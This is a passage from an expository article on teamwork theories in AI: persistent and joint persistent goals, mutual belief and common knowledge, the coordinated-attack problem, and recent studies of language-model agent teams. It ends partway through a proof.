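# Joint intentions and mutual belief in teamwork: why conflicting beliefs count as a failure of the team

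## Agents, goals and plans: the background

Theories of teamwork in artificial intelligence are attempts to state what must be true of several agents for them to count as acting together. An agent here is anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them, whether a program, a robot or a person. The theories date from around 1990 and grew out of work on how a single agent commits itself to a goal. Under these theories, a team exists only while its members agree on certain matters, above all whether their common goal is still open and which plan they are carrying out. Conflicting beliefs about these matters therefore count as a failure of the team, not just one member's mistake.

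Kalech and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, give the example of four robots carrying a table. One robot puts its end down while the other three still hold theirs up. The robot that let go believes the table has reached its destination, and the others believe it has not. All four can easily notice that they disagree. Finding out why is harder, because a robot with a broken gripper might also have put its end down.

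Each robot is behaving sensibly given what it believes, since a robot should stop if the job is done and carry on if it is not. At least one of them has a false belief, probably because of a bad sensor reading. The error matters because the four robots had to let go together, which a report on the sensor alone would leave out.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses road traffic to distinguish teamwork from mere coordination. Drivers act at the same time, and signs and rules keep them out of each other's way, but they are not working as a team. If one driver believes she has arrived, she parks, and it does no harm that the drivers behind her believe they have further to go.

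Suppose A is leading B home in a convoy, each intends to do his part, and each knows the other intends it. If A then realises that he does not know where B lives, he drops his intention as hopeless, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off without telling B why. Levesque and colleagues conclude that a convoy requires more than individual intentions, even when everyone knows about them. They propose the joint persistent goal, a shared commitment that obliges any member who privately drops it to tell the others. They build it from an account of a single agent's commitment, which is based on two operators, one for belief and one for goals.

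### Belief and goal

(BEL x p) means that agent x believes p, and (GOAL x p) means that x has p as a goal. Both are defined using possible worlds, where a world is one complete course of events through time. At any moment, some worlds fit x's beliefs, and x believes p exactly when p is true in all of them. For example, the first robot believes the table is at its destination, so the table is there in every world that fits the robot's beliefs. If the robot's battery is full in some of these worlds and low in others, the robot has no belief about which it is. Similarly, x has p as a goal exactly when p is true in all the worlds that x has chosen to aim at.

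The logic puts conditions on these sets of worlds, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out in full. For belief they amount to the following:

- At least one world always fits the agent's beliefs. No world contains both p and its negation, so an agent never believes both.
- An agent that believes p also believes that it believes p.
- An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not.

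Logicians call this system KD45. The last two conditions are known as introspection, which Levesque and colleagues also assume for goals. The conditions don't require the real world to be among the worlds that fit an agent's beliefs, so beliefs can be false. A further condition, realism, requires the worlds an agent aims at to be among those it believes possible. An agent therefore cannot have as a goal something it believes will never happen. Oddly, realism also makes whatever an agent believes inevitable one of its goals. Creel and colleagues call the goal operator "choice", which is perhaps the better word.

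This is a strong idealisation. An agent that believes whatever holds in all the fitting worlds also believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real robot or person does. Creel and colleagues concede that their revision of the theory has the same problem.

For teams, the most important point is that these conditions apply to each agent separately. The first robot believes that the table has arrived and the second believes that it has not, but each belief is consistent with everything else that robot believes. The two robots' beliefs contradict each other, and no axiom forbids this. Introspection likewise gives a robot perfect access only to its own beliefs. It must infer its neighbour's beliefs or be told them.

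### The persistent goal

A goal that an agent might drop at any moment is of little use to anyone who relies on it. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made commitment precise by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Levesque and colleagues restated the idea, in slightly different form, for use in their theory of joint action:

(PGOAL x p q) = (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◊p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◊p))

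Here ◊p means that p is true now or at some later point, □¬p means that p is false from now on, and (UNTIL a b) means that b stays true until a becomes true.

Take an office robot, x, with one errand. Let p be "the parcel is on Ana's desk" and q be "Ana wants the parcel".

- (BEL x ¬p): the robot believes that the parcel is not on the desk yet. Without this there would be no errand.
- (GOAL x ◊p): in all the futures it aims at, the parcel gets there sooner or later.
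- The UNTIL clause: the robot keeps that goal until it believes that the parcel is on the desk, or that the parcel will never be there, or that Ana does not want it.

If the robot can drop its goal only under the first two conditions, it is what Levesque and colleagues call "fanatically" committed. It would go on looking for the parcel after Ana had left the company. The condition q typically states the larger goal that the errand serves, so that the robot can also drop the errand when that larger goal lapses.

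The three exits work slightly differently. Once the robot believes that the parcel is on the desk, the first clause is false and the persistent goal is over. If it believes that the parcel went into the shredder, realism rules out delivery as a goal. If it believes that Ana no longer wants the parcel, the formula permits it to stop but does not require it to.

All three conditions for dropping a goal depend on what the agent believes. If a colleague has already put the parcel on Ana's desk and the robot does not know, it goes on searching. If the robot mistakes another desk for Ana's, it drops the goal without completing the errand, but it has broken no rule. The robot that put down the table also dropped its goal because of a belief, and it broke no rule either.

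An intention is a persistent goal of having done an action while believing throughout that one was doing it. A robot that knocks the parcel onto the right desk by accident has achieved p without carrying out its intention.

Creel and colleagues address several faults that Singh found in this theory in 1992. One is that an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that p is still false, but a robot that has just rung a bell believes that it has just rung a bell. Creel and colleagues repair this by having the agent intend each action for the sake of an expected outcome, which differs from one ring to the next. Singh also criticised a theorem that a persistent goal will eventually come true if the agent is never wrong in believing p achieved and does not come to think p impossible before dropping the goal. The theorem doesn't require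 the agent to do anything. The repair is to assume that agents do not put things off for ever.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) adds that the 1990 theory left the "other reasons" for dropping a goal unanalysed, and that later logics of belief, desire and intention took intention as primitive instead of copying the definition. Levesque and colleagues had partly acknowledged the gap in a footnote, where they remark that a changing set of priorities, under which a goal could be dropped for a more important one, would do better than q.

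Most of these objections concern what an intention is. The theory of teams can withstand them because it depends mainly on the idea that an agent keeps a goal until it believes one of a few specific things. The failure to specify what q can be is a bigger problem, since the team version of the definition also includes q and doesn't specify it either.

### Plan hierarchies

A persistent goal does not specify what the agent should do next. The robots and simulated pilots in this literature choose their actions using a plan hierarchy, a tree with the whole mission at its root and simple actions at its leaves. Each plan in the tree has selection conditions, which must hold before the agent may adopt it, and termination conditions, which end it. The agent checks both against its own beliefs. At any moment, a single path from root to leaf is active and controls what the agent does.

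Kaminka and Tambe's *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000) uses such a tree for helicopter pilots in a battlefield simulator. A team of one scout and two attackers flies to a way-point, where the attackers land and wait while the scout goes ahead to look for the enemy. While the team flies to the way-point, each pilot's path through the tree runs from execute-mission at the root through fly-flight-plan down to low-level flight. Fly-flight-plan ends when the pilot believes it has seen the enemy, detected the way-point or received an order to halt. Detecting the way-point is also the selection condition of the next plan, wait-at-point, so this one new belief switches a pilot from one branch of the tree to another.

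Termination conditions play the same role here as the conditions for dropping a persistent goal. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) makes this link explicit. In Tambe's system, termination conditions are those under which a plan is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

Some plans in the tree belong to the whole team. Tambe's earlier pilots could not mark these, because each pilot's tree represented only that pilot's own activities. The program represented engaging the enemy, which involves the entire company, in the same way as hiding one's own helicopter behind a hill. Teamwork depended on coordination rules written by hand for particular situations, and these kept failing in unforeseen ones. In one exercise, the company commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position.

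A team plan is one that all members must start and stop together. Individual plans sit below it, and members may choose different ones. When the attackers land and the scout flies on, they behave differently, but all three are correctly carrying out the team plan wait-at-point. A pilot still following fly-flight-plan at that moment would be in disagreement with the others. Kalech and Kaminka define a disagreement as a case where a team plan is on one member's active path but not on another's. This test needs some care in large teams, where sub-teams may properly carry out different team plans, and Kaminka and Tambe begin with teams that have no such divisions.

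In the table example, "carry" is a team plan that ends when the table is believed to have arrived. Below it, each robot has an individual plan to hold up its own end. A robot that grips higher than the rest because the floor slopes differs from them only in its individual plan, but the robot that put its end down has left "carry" while three others are still executing it.

### From joint intentions to language-model teams

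The later work first addressed what a team must agree on, then how a program can keep to that agreement, and finally what to do when agreement fails.

- 1990 and 1991: Levesque and colleagues defined joint commitment and joint intention, and Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argued that what agents get in return for the overhead is a way of sharing a load that is robust against certain failures and misunderstandings.
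- 1990 to 1996: the SharedPlans theory of Grosz, Sidner and Kraus added agreement on a recipe, meaning the steps by which the group will reach its goal, which in practice is often only partly filled in.
- 1995: Jennings's GRATE* put a related theory, joint responsibility, to work in industrial systems, on the ground that members who share a goal and follow different routes to it can cancel out each other's efforts.
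- 1997: Tambe's STEAM turned the theories into about 300 general rules that could move from one application to another, and added a calculation of when a message is worth its cost.
- 1999: Tambe and Jung (1999), in *The Benefits of Arguing in a Team*, presented CONSA, a system in which team members settle conflicts by giving each other arguments.
- 2000: Kaminka and Tambe showed how an agent can detect a disagreement by watching its teammates, and made a first attempt at tracing it to the beliefs behind it.
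- 2007: Kalech and Kaminka compared six methods for that tracing on thousands of failure cases, measuring what each costs in messages and computation.

Teams of large language model agents have renewed interest in the subject. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) still cites the papers of 1991 and 1996 for the idea that a plan is a form of joint commitment. The new agents are quite different from Tambe's pilots. According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), each agent keeps its own local context and sees only part of the task, and they exchange messages in ordinary, ambiguous language instead of the fixed protocols that older systems used.

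*CooperBench* (2026) reports, based on the failed joint runs of five models, that communication alone did not improve coordination among coding agents. The agents told each other their plans and then did not keep to them, or failed to anticipate what their partners were doing. The models were available by January 2026, so the failure rates may well have changed since.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) is closer to the table example. It studies pairs of agents in which one plans and the other acts. The two can interpret the state of the task differently even while the actor follows the sub-goal it was given. Making both interpretations explicit and reconciling them improved coordination, with no outside check on which one was true. Agents can therefore agree and still be wrong. If four robots all wrongly believe they have arrived, they will put the table down together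 in the wrong place.

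## Mutual belief: what it is for a team to share a belief

Four robots need more than the same belief to put a table down together. Each has to expect the others to let go when it does, so each also needs beliefs about what the others believe. In theories of teamwork, "mutual belief" means all of these beliefs together.

### Two definitions

Write E p for "everyone in the team believes p", E²p for "everyone believes E p", E³p for "everyone believes E²p", and so on. Mutual belief is all of these levels at once:

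MB p = E p ∧ E²p ∧ E³p ∧ …

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, build the same ladder for knowledge. They also give a definition without an endless list, which in terms of belief becomes:

MB p ≡ E(p ∧ MB p)

The team mutually believes p exactly when every member believes p and also believes that the team mutually believes p. Mutual belief appears on both sides of this definition, so we have to treat the definition as an equation and find what satisfies it.

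The endless list E p, E²p, E³p and so on holds exactly when everyone believes both p and the list itself. Here E p means that everyone believes p, and E²p means that everyone believes E p. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that fit its beliefs, so believing every item on a list is the same as believing the whole list. If everyone believes p, E p, E²p and the rest, then E p, E²p, E³p and the rest all hold, which is the original list.

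In the other direction, let X be any statement for which X ≡ E(p ∧ X). If X holds, everyone believes p, which is E p. Everyone also believes X, and X implies E p, so everyone believes E p, which is E²p. Repeating the step yields every level, so any solution to the equation implies the whole list. A contradiction is also a solution, though a useless one, so the definition has to specify the weakest solution, the one that all the others imply. Logicians call it the greatest fixed point.

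A team mutually believes p (MB p) exactly when p is true in every world that can be reached from the actual world in one or more steps, where each step goes from a world to one that fits some member's beliefs there. A single reachable world where p is false is enough to rule out mutual belief, however many steps it takes to get there. For example, if robot 1 thinks that robot 2 may think that the table is still short of its destination, the team does not mutually believe that the table has arrived.

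### What mutual belief is not

Everyone on a team can believe p without the team mutually believing it, and Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show why the difference matters. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. If the children reason perfectly and answer simultaneously, they all say no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy ones say yes the kth time.

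Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Each can see mud before their father speaks, so both already know what he tells them. But Alice does not know whether she is muddy. If she is clean, Bob sees no mud, so until their father speaks she cannot be sure that Bob knows there is any. When Bob then says no to the first question, Alice can work out that he sees mud and that it must be hers. Without the remark, she could learn nothing from his "no", and the children would go on saying no forever. It would not have helped if their father had told each child privately.

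A team may also hold a belief only in the sense that someone could work it out by pooling what the members believe. For example, if one robot believes that the table is at the blue door and another believes that the blue door is the destination, their beliefs together imply that the table has arrived, even if neither robot believes it has. Halpern and Moses call the equivalent for knowledge distributed knowledge. Pooling works less well for beliefs than for knowledge, because beliefs can be false and so can contradict each other. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) define distributed belief as what follows from the members' combined beliefs, each weighted by its strength, and they use the contradictions to measure disagreement.

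Their example is a committee judging a research project. Ann believes the idea is innovative, while Cath believes it is not. Bob believes the applicants are of high scientific standard, while John believes they are not. The disagreement is the smallest total strength of beliefs that one would have to delete to make the committee's combined beliefs consistent. If Ann's belief has strength 3, Cath's 1, and Bob's and John's 2 each, the disagreement is 1 + 2 = 3, from deleting Cath's belief and either Bob's or John's.

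Unlike mutual belief, common knowledge requires p to be true. Also, if even one member knows that p is common knowledge, then p is common knowledge. Mutual belief lacks this property, because a robot can believe that its team mutually believes p and be wrong, and it may be unable to detect the error from its own beliefs.

### Counting the levels

Two robots, A and B, carry a table and talk over a radio link that sometimes loses messages. A detects that the table has arrived (p) and reports it to B. Each robot trusts what the other sends, but a sender cannot tell whether its message got through.

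| Messages delivered | Highest level that holds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, since only A believes p | B does not believe p |
| 1: A's report | E p | A does not believe that B believes p |
| 2: B's acknowledgement | E²p | B does not believe that A believes that B believes p |
| 3: A's acknowledgement of that | E³p | A does not believe that B believes that A believes that B believes p |

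Each delivery adds one level. After k deliveries the team has level k but not level k + 1, because whoever sent the last message does not know whether it arrived.

### The coordinated attack

Halpern and Moses show that for some tasks no finite level of belief about each other's beliefs is enough. They use a problem that Gray posed in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they win, but if one attacks alone he loses. They have no plan to begin with, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Even if the messenger gets through every time, no number of trips is enough to make both generals sure.

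The answer is that no number is enough. The proof goes by induction on the number of messages delivered.

1. With no deliveries, the second general has never heard of the attack, so a joint attack is impossible.
2. Assume that k deliveries are not enough, and suppose that some procedure leads the generals to attack after k + 1.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had not.
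4. The procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, so the other general must attack even if the last message never reaches him.
5. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k deliveries are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

If the procedure is correct, then whenever both generals attack, they have common knowledge that both are attacking. What a general does depends only on what he has seen, so if he attacks, he attacks in every situation that looks the same to him. Because the procedure is correct, the other general attacks in all of those situations too, so each knows that both are attacking. This is true in every situation in which they attack, so each also knows that the other knows it, and so on through every level. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) generalises this result to agents that act simultaneously, who must have common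 knowledge of every condition necessary for their action.

Halpern and Moses also prove that when a channel can lose any message, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. Since the generals would not attack if no messages arrived, they never attack.

Even a channel that never loses a message can fail in this way. Suppose a message from R2 to D2 arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and has no timestamp. R2 has to wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it. D2 cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so R2 must wait another ε seconds before it knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has it. Each further level takes another ε seconds, so the two never reach common knowledge. They would reach it after ε seconds if the delay were always exactly ε, or if R2 wrote the time on the message and both read the same clock.

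These results are about knowledge. The generals can still reach mutual belief with one delivery if they take it for granted that messengers arrive and each assumes that the other does the same. But if the messenger fails to arrive, the sender believes in an agreement that does not exist. Agents whose beliefs never go beyond their evidence cannot make these assumptions, so they cannot reach mutual belief this way, just as the generals cannot reach common knowledge.

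### Public events and co-presence

The muddy children's father avoids this difficulty with one public announcement. He speaks to all the children at once, and each child who hears him also sees the others hearing him. Everyone then believes both that there is mud and that he has announced it publicly. Because they believe the announcement was public, they also believe that everyone else holds the same two beliefs, and every further level of belief about each other's beliefs follows. The argument against the generals relied on a sender who could not tell whether his last message had arrived, but the father has no such doubt.

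Clark and Marshall (1981), whose work Halpern and Moses draw on, call this co-presence. They say common knowledge can also come from belonging to a community, which is why licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means. A team of robots can acquire its rules and plans in the same way if its designers install them in every robot before the mission.

Strictly speaking, though, co-presence does not produce common knowledge either. The children do not all take in the sentence at exactly the same instant, and Halpern and Moses prove that no new common knowledge can arise when there is any imprecision about timing. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that two people who shake hands on a deal would then lack common knowledge of it. They attribute the problem to the definition of common knowledge and propose one that ties each person's knowledge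 to an event instead of a shared instant: the sender, as she sends the message, knows that the receiver, as he receives it, knows that the sender, as she sent it, knew, and so on. On this definition, even a note sent by carrier pigeon, which takes seven or eight hours to arrive, produces common knowledge.

However, the pigeon must still be certain to arrive. The new definition requires two events that either both happen or both fail to happen, and if the channel can lose messages, a message can be sent but never received. So it seems that the problem with small delays came mostly from a definition that was too strict, while the problem with lost messages is real.

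### What working systems use instead

Programs cannot store endless levels of nested belief, so their designers approximate mutual belief with fewer. In *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2005), a helicopter team begins its mission plan when it mutually believes that it is at the starting point. In practice, each helicopter checks whether it privately believes that all members believe this. Nair and Tambe acknowledge the approximation, which they use because endless nesting is hard to implement.

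The two robots and the radio link illustrate the loss. Suppose each robot puts down its end of the table as soon as it privately believes that both believe p. B meets this condition when A's message arrives, since B believes p and A has just told it that p. A meets it only when B's acknowledgement arrives. If the acknowledgement is lost, B lets go while A is still holding on. This is the accident from the opening example, except that neither robot has a false belief. Both rightly believe that the table has arrived, and B rightly believes that they both believe it. Requiring another level or two of belief before letting go only changes which lost message causes the accident. Whether another acknowledgement is worth sending is a separate calculation.

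Halpern and Moses offer weaker states that some real channels can produce:

- If every broadcast reaches all members within ε seconds of each other, the team can have ε-common knowledge. This is enough for actions that need to happen within ε seconds of one another.
- If every message arrives but may take any length of time, the team can have eventual common knowledge, which is enough when all members must act sooner or later.
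- If members agree on a clock reading by which a message will have arrived, they can have timestamped common knowledge: each knows the fact when its own clock shows that time. How close together they then act depends on how well their clocks agree.

The two definitions at the start of this section are not equivalent for eventual common knowledge. If acknowledgements went back and forth between the two generals forever, the generals would reach each finite level at some time but would still not have eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses therefore define it by the fixed point.

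None of this solves the generals' problem. No procedure can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But a procedure can make this very likely. If each messenger has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting lost, a general who sends three and then attacks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking alone.

A team can also act as if it had common knowledge. Halpern and Moses argue that this is safe when no member will ever observe anything that contradicts the assumption. Distributed databases nearly meet this condition. Their sites record a transaction at slightly different moments, so their histories briefly disagree, and the risk depends on what the sites do during that time.

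### Is mutual belief necessary?

The theories of 1990 and after assumed that members of a team must mutually believe that they will all do their part, because each does so only if they believe that the others will. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, dispute this with another story about generals. General Y finds an enemy that she is too weak to defeat. General Z will arrive at noon the next day, but Y has to leave before then. As her training recommends, she sets traps across the enemy's line of retreat and leaves a soldier behind to inform Z. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z, and gives up hope. Z arrives at noon and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

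Y and Z defeated the enemy jointly, but they never had mutual belief. Before noon Z did not know that there was an enemy, and from 11:30 Y believed that Z would never come. Each still had the right beliefs when it was time to act, which Friedenberg and Halpern call time-stamped common belief. Every member i has a time t(i), and Eᵗp means that each member i believes p at t(i). The team has time-stamped common belief in p when Eᵗp, EᵗEᵗp and so on are all true.

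In a second version, Y sets traps in one place and later in another, so no single time works for her. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define Eᵃp to mean that every member believes p whenever that member is acting for the group. Action-stamped common belief in p means that Eᵃp holds, Eᵃ(Eᵃp) holds, and so on without end. The definition also works for groups whose membership changes, such as firefighters who arrive at a fire one after another.

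They then prove a theorem. Let χ be the statement that all members do their part whenever they are supposed to. Consider a model, meaning a set of possible courses of events together with what each agent believes at each moment. The following two conditions are equivalent:

- At every moment in every course of events, any member who is acting for the group believes χ.
- At every moment in every course of events, χ is action-stamped common belief.

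The equivalence holds because the higher levels of the ladder lead only to situations that some member considers possible while acting. If acting members consider only χ-situations possible, χ holds in every situation those levels lead to. This proof doesn't depend on the content of χ, so the equivalence also holds for any other statement.

The theorem assumes its first condition rather than proving that joint behaviour must satisfy it. Friedenberg and Halpern propose the condition as something we would want of joint behaviour, and support it with an example of two bank robbers who, by luck and unknown to each other, each disable half of the alarms. The condition is strong, since it must hold throughout the model and not just on the occasion in question. If we accept it, the endless ladder follows, but the theorem gives no reason to accept the ladder to someone who rejects the condition.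 *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) had already reached a related result, characterising coordination between agents that act at different times by nested knowledge at each point of action.

The change affects what a robot would do in another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples. Rescuers enter a collapsed building and prop up the roof so that a robot can remove it. They expect the robot in two to three hours, but it takes nearly eight. By then, the robot must allow that they may have given up on it. A robot that requires mutual belief would not start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery, whereas one that considers only what the rescuers believed while they were working would go ahead.

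This changes little for the table example, because the robots must let go simultaneously, and Friedenberg and Halpern accept that simultaneous action still requires ordinary mutual belief. But the generals example does show that a conflict of beliefs can be harmless if it arises after one member has finished its part.

### Objections from philosophers

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. According to *Concessive Joint Action* (Miki 2022), the leading theorists hold that people who act jointly must share an intention and have common knowledge that they share it. One argument for this is that I plan around your intentions, and can plan only around what I know. This gives me a reason to know what you intend, but it is much less clear that it gives me a reason to reach the tenth level of "I know that you know that I know".

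Blomberg (2016) argued that people can act jointly while wrong about each other's intentions. Suppose that two brothers carry a table upstairs. One means it for the study and the other for the bedroom, and each assumes that the other has the same room in mind. They still carry it to the landing together. Schönherr (2019), in *Lucky joint action*, goes further and describes a case in which common knowledge of the intentions would have prevented the joint action. The brothers might be such a case if, had they known each other's intentions, they would have quarrelled and never lifted the table.

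Friedenberg and Halpern find Blomberg's case convincing but reply that it does not affect their result, because their theorem concerns beliefs about what the others will do, not why they will do it. This seems right, since the brothers need to agree about when to lift but can disagree about the study until they reach the landing.

Ludwig objects more directly that people can act together without being sure the others will do their part. Friedenberg and Halpern grant this for some kinds of cooperation and restrict their claim to the strict kind, in which one member's failure can make everyone else's effort useless. Roy and Schwenkenbecher propose that pooled knowledge is enough for a shared intention, because in a group of rational agents it would lead someone to step forward as coordinator. Friedenberg and Halpern consider the proposal worth studying but leave open when pooled knowledge would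 produce the beliefs their theorem requires.

### Can language models tell what a group mutually believes?

An observer, or a program that joins a team, has to infer the team's shared beliefs from what its members say and do. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*. Groups of four people had to build a structure from large Lego blocks. Three "directors" each had a picture of the structure from a different side, and only the fourth person, the builder, could touch the blocks. No director could solve the puzzle alone. The researchers annotated the speech, gestures and block movements in ten sessions and gave the models these annotations instead of the video.

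They calculated a group's common ground, meaning what it had agreed on, with three rules: people believe what they see, what they say, and what their actions imply. A statement about the blocks entered the common ground of two or more people when they all accepted it at the same time. This common ground is closer to E p for part of the group than to mutual belief, although most of the statements were made in front of everyone.

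The scores below measure the overlap between two sets of statements over a whole session, averaged over nine groups. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The last column gives the result of working out the structure from the calculated common ground, without a language model.

| Task | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (4B) | GPT-5-mini / GPT-5 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
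| Infer the structure from block movements alone | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | – |
| Infer the structure from speech, gestures and movements | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Infer the common ground | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 | – |

The models did poorly at inferring the common ground, but the standard used to score them is doubtful. It comes from the same rules, which recovered only part of what the groups built, so a model could lose points for correct answers where the rules erred. Two of the models are also very small, and newer models may well do better.

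The tenth group took almost 54 minutes, against an average of seven for the others, and what it built did not match the directors' pictures. For this group, Qwen3 and the GPT-5 models matched the calculated common ground perfectly. Zhu and colleagues explain that the members were so confused that they had little common ground to find. The models could apparently detect that a group had agreed on almost nothing, but they had trouble identifying what was agreed in groups that had agreed on a good deal.

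## Joint persistent goals and joint intentions

The members of a group can mutually believe that each intends to do its part and still not be a team. Levesque and colleagues show this with the example of a two-car convoy, then use mutual belief to define the commitment the convoy lacks.

### Why good intentions do not hold a convoy together

A drives ahead and B follows until B knows his own way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe that both have this intention. Levesque and colleagues take these conditions to be essentially the account of joint intention proposed by Tuomela and Miller, and later by Grosz and Sidner. This may be unfair to Tuomela, since *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes his "we-intentions" as based on agreement and groups him with philosophers who think a shared intention is a different attitude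 from an ordinary one. Their argument against the view still works even if Tuomela does not hold it.

A can abandon the convoy without telling B once he realises that he cannot lead B home. Likewise, once B recognises his own neighbourhood, he has achieved his goal and can pull over to enjoy the scenery without caring what A thinks.

The convoy is in trouble if each driver thinks the other might make such a discovery, even if both are considerate and neither ever makes one.

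- A makes a turn that B did not expect. B wrongly concludes that A can no longer lead him, and makes other plans for getting home.
- B pulls over because his car is failing. A concludes that B now knows the way, and drives on.
- A would in fact stop if B stopped, but B does not realise this. He keeps driving a failing car for fear that A will misread a stop.

The misunderstandings can get deeper and deeper, like the levels of belief about belief in the previous section. Nobody means any harm in these cases, and in the last one nobody has misread anything yet.

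A real convoy is more robust than this. A signals when it is time to start. The two try to stay in sight of each other, and neither pulls over without the other knowing. B signals when he knows his way, and until that signal A assumes that B is still following. Levesque and colleagues want all of this to follow from what it means to act together, without the drivers having to agree on each point separately.

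### A definition that collapses

The obvious first step is to treat the two drivers as one agent and replace belief with mutual belief in the definition of a persistent goal. Write (MB x y p) for "x and y mutually believe p". The attempted definition of a joint persistent goal is then:

(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (MG x y p))

where (MG x y p) = (MB x y (GOAL x ◊p) ∧ (GOAL y ◊p))

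In words, x and y mutually believe that p is not yet true, and they have p as a mutual goal, meaning they mutually believe that they both want it to be true. They keep this goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that q, their reason for wanting it, no longer holds.

Henry Kautz noticed that the last clause is false if only one driver comes to believe the goal is impossible. Suppose A believes that he will never get B home, while B still thinks that all is well. An agent cannot aim at something it believes will never happen, so A no longer has the goal, and the mutual goal is gone. But the clause required the mutual goal to last until both drivers mutually believed that the job was over.

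An UNTIL clause describes the whole future from the moment we evaluate it, so if A makes his discovery at noon, the two had no joint persistent goal when they set off either. Only groups whose members never learn anything privately could have one.

Loosening the clause does not help, because if either driver could drop the goal as soon as the two no longer mutually believed it to be achievable, any uncertainty about the other driver would dissolve the agreement. Uncertainty is what broke up the first convoy. In the lecture slides *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*, Stone (2005) asks students why one proposal, mutually known intentions, is too weak, and why the other, mutual knowledge that has to last until everyone knows the activity is over, is too strong.

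### The weak goal

A single agent that discovers its goal to be impossible knows at once that it has discovered this, because it has introspective access to its own beliefs. A team has nothing of the kind. When one member finds out, the team should give up the goal, but the team as a whole does not yet know enough to do so. Levesque and colleagues fill the gap by giving the member who finds out the goal of telling the others. They call the resulting state a weak goal:

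(WG x y p) = [¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◊p)] ∨ [(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◊(MB x y p))] ∨ [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◊(MB x y □¬p))]

So x has p as a weak goal relative to y when x is in one of three states:

- **Still working:** x does not believe that p is true, and wants it to become true.
- **Done:** x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.
- **Hopeless:** x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

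The final definition of a joint persistent goal differs from the failed one only at the end, where a weaker condition takes the place of the mutual goal:

(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL CLOSED (WMG x y p))

where CLOSED is short for the three-part condition in square brackets in the failed definition, and (WMG x y p) = (MB x y (WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p))

A and B start out mutually believing that p is not yet true and that both want it. Until they mutually believe that p has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p at least as a weak goal. A can therefore count only on B wanting either to finish the convoy or to tell A why not.

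The definition covers two agents, but Tambe restates it for a team of any size, with mutual belief among all the members.

### What follows from the definition

Levesque and colleagues prove five theorems. The first shows that if x and y are the same agent, a joint persistent goal is just a persistent goal, which confirms that the definition generalises the individual case. An agent mutually believes with itself whatever it believes, so the "done" and "hopeless" states end the commitment as soon as they arise, leaving only "still working" while the commitment lasts.

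The second theorem is that if x and y have a joint persistent goal p, each also has p as an individual persistent goal. If, at any later moment, x believes neither that p is true nor that p is impossible, then x and y do not mutually believe either one, so x still has the weak goal. Because x holds neither belief, the "done" and "hopeless" states do not apply, so x must be in the "still working" state, in which it wants p.

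The philosopher John Searle asked where individual intentions come from if a joint intention is more than their sum, given that only individuals act. On this account, they follow from the joint commitment. The account also implies that B cannot give up the convoy just because he suspects that A has given it up, or that A suspects B has. Only a belief about the convoy itself releases B from working towards it.

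The third theorem describes what happens after a private discovery of failure:

(JPG x y p) ∧ … ⊃ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p)] [((BEL x □¬p) ∧ ¬(MB x y □¬p)) ⊃ (PGOAL x (MB x y □¬p))])

If x comes to believe that p is impossible, and the two agents do not yet mutually believe this, x acquires a persistent goal that they come to mutually believe it. The proof follows.

1. They do not yet mutually believe that p is settled, so the UNTIL clause is still in force, and x believes that it has the weak goal.
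2. A weak goal consists of x's own beliefs and goals. Introspection makes x right about these, so x really does have the weak goal.
3. x believes that p will never be true. That rules out "still working" and "done", and leaves "hopeless".
4. So x wants the two of them to believe mutually that p is impossible, and goes on wanting it for as long as x holds the belief and the clause is in force.

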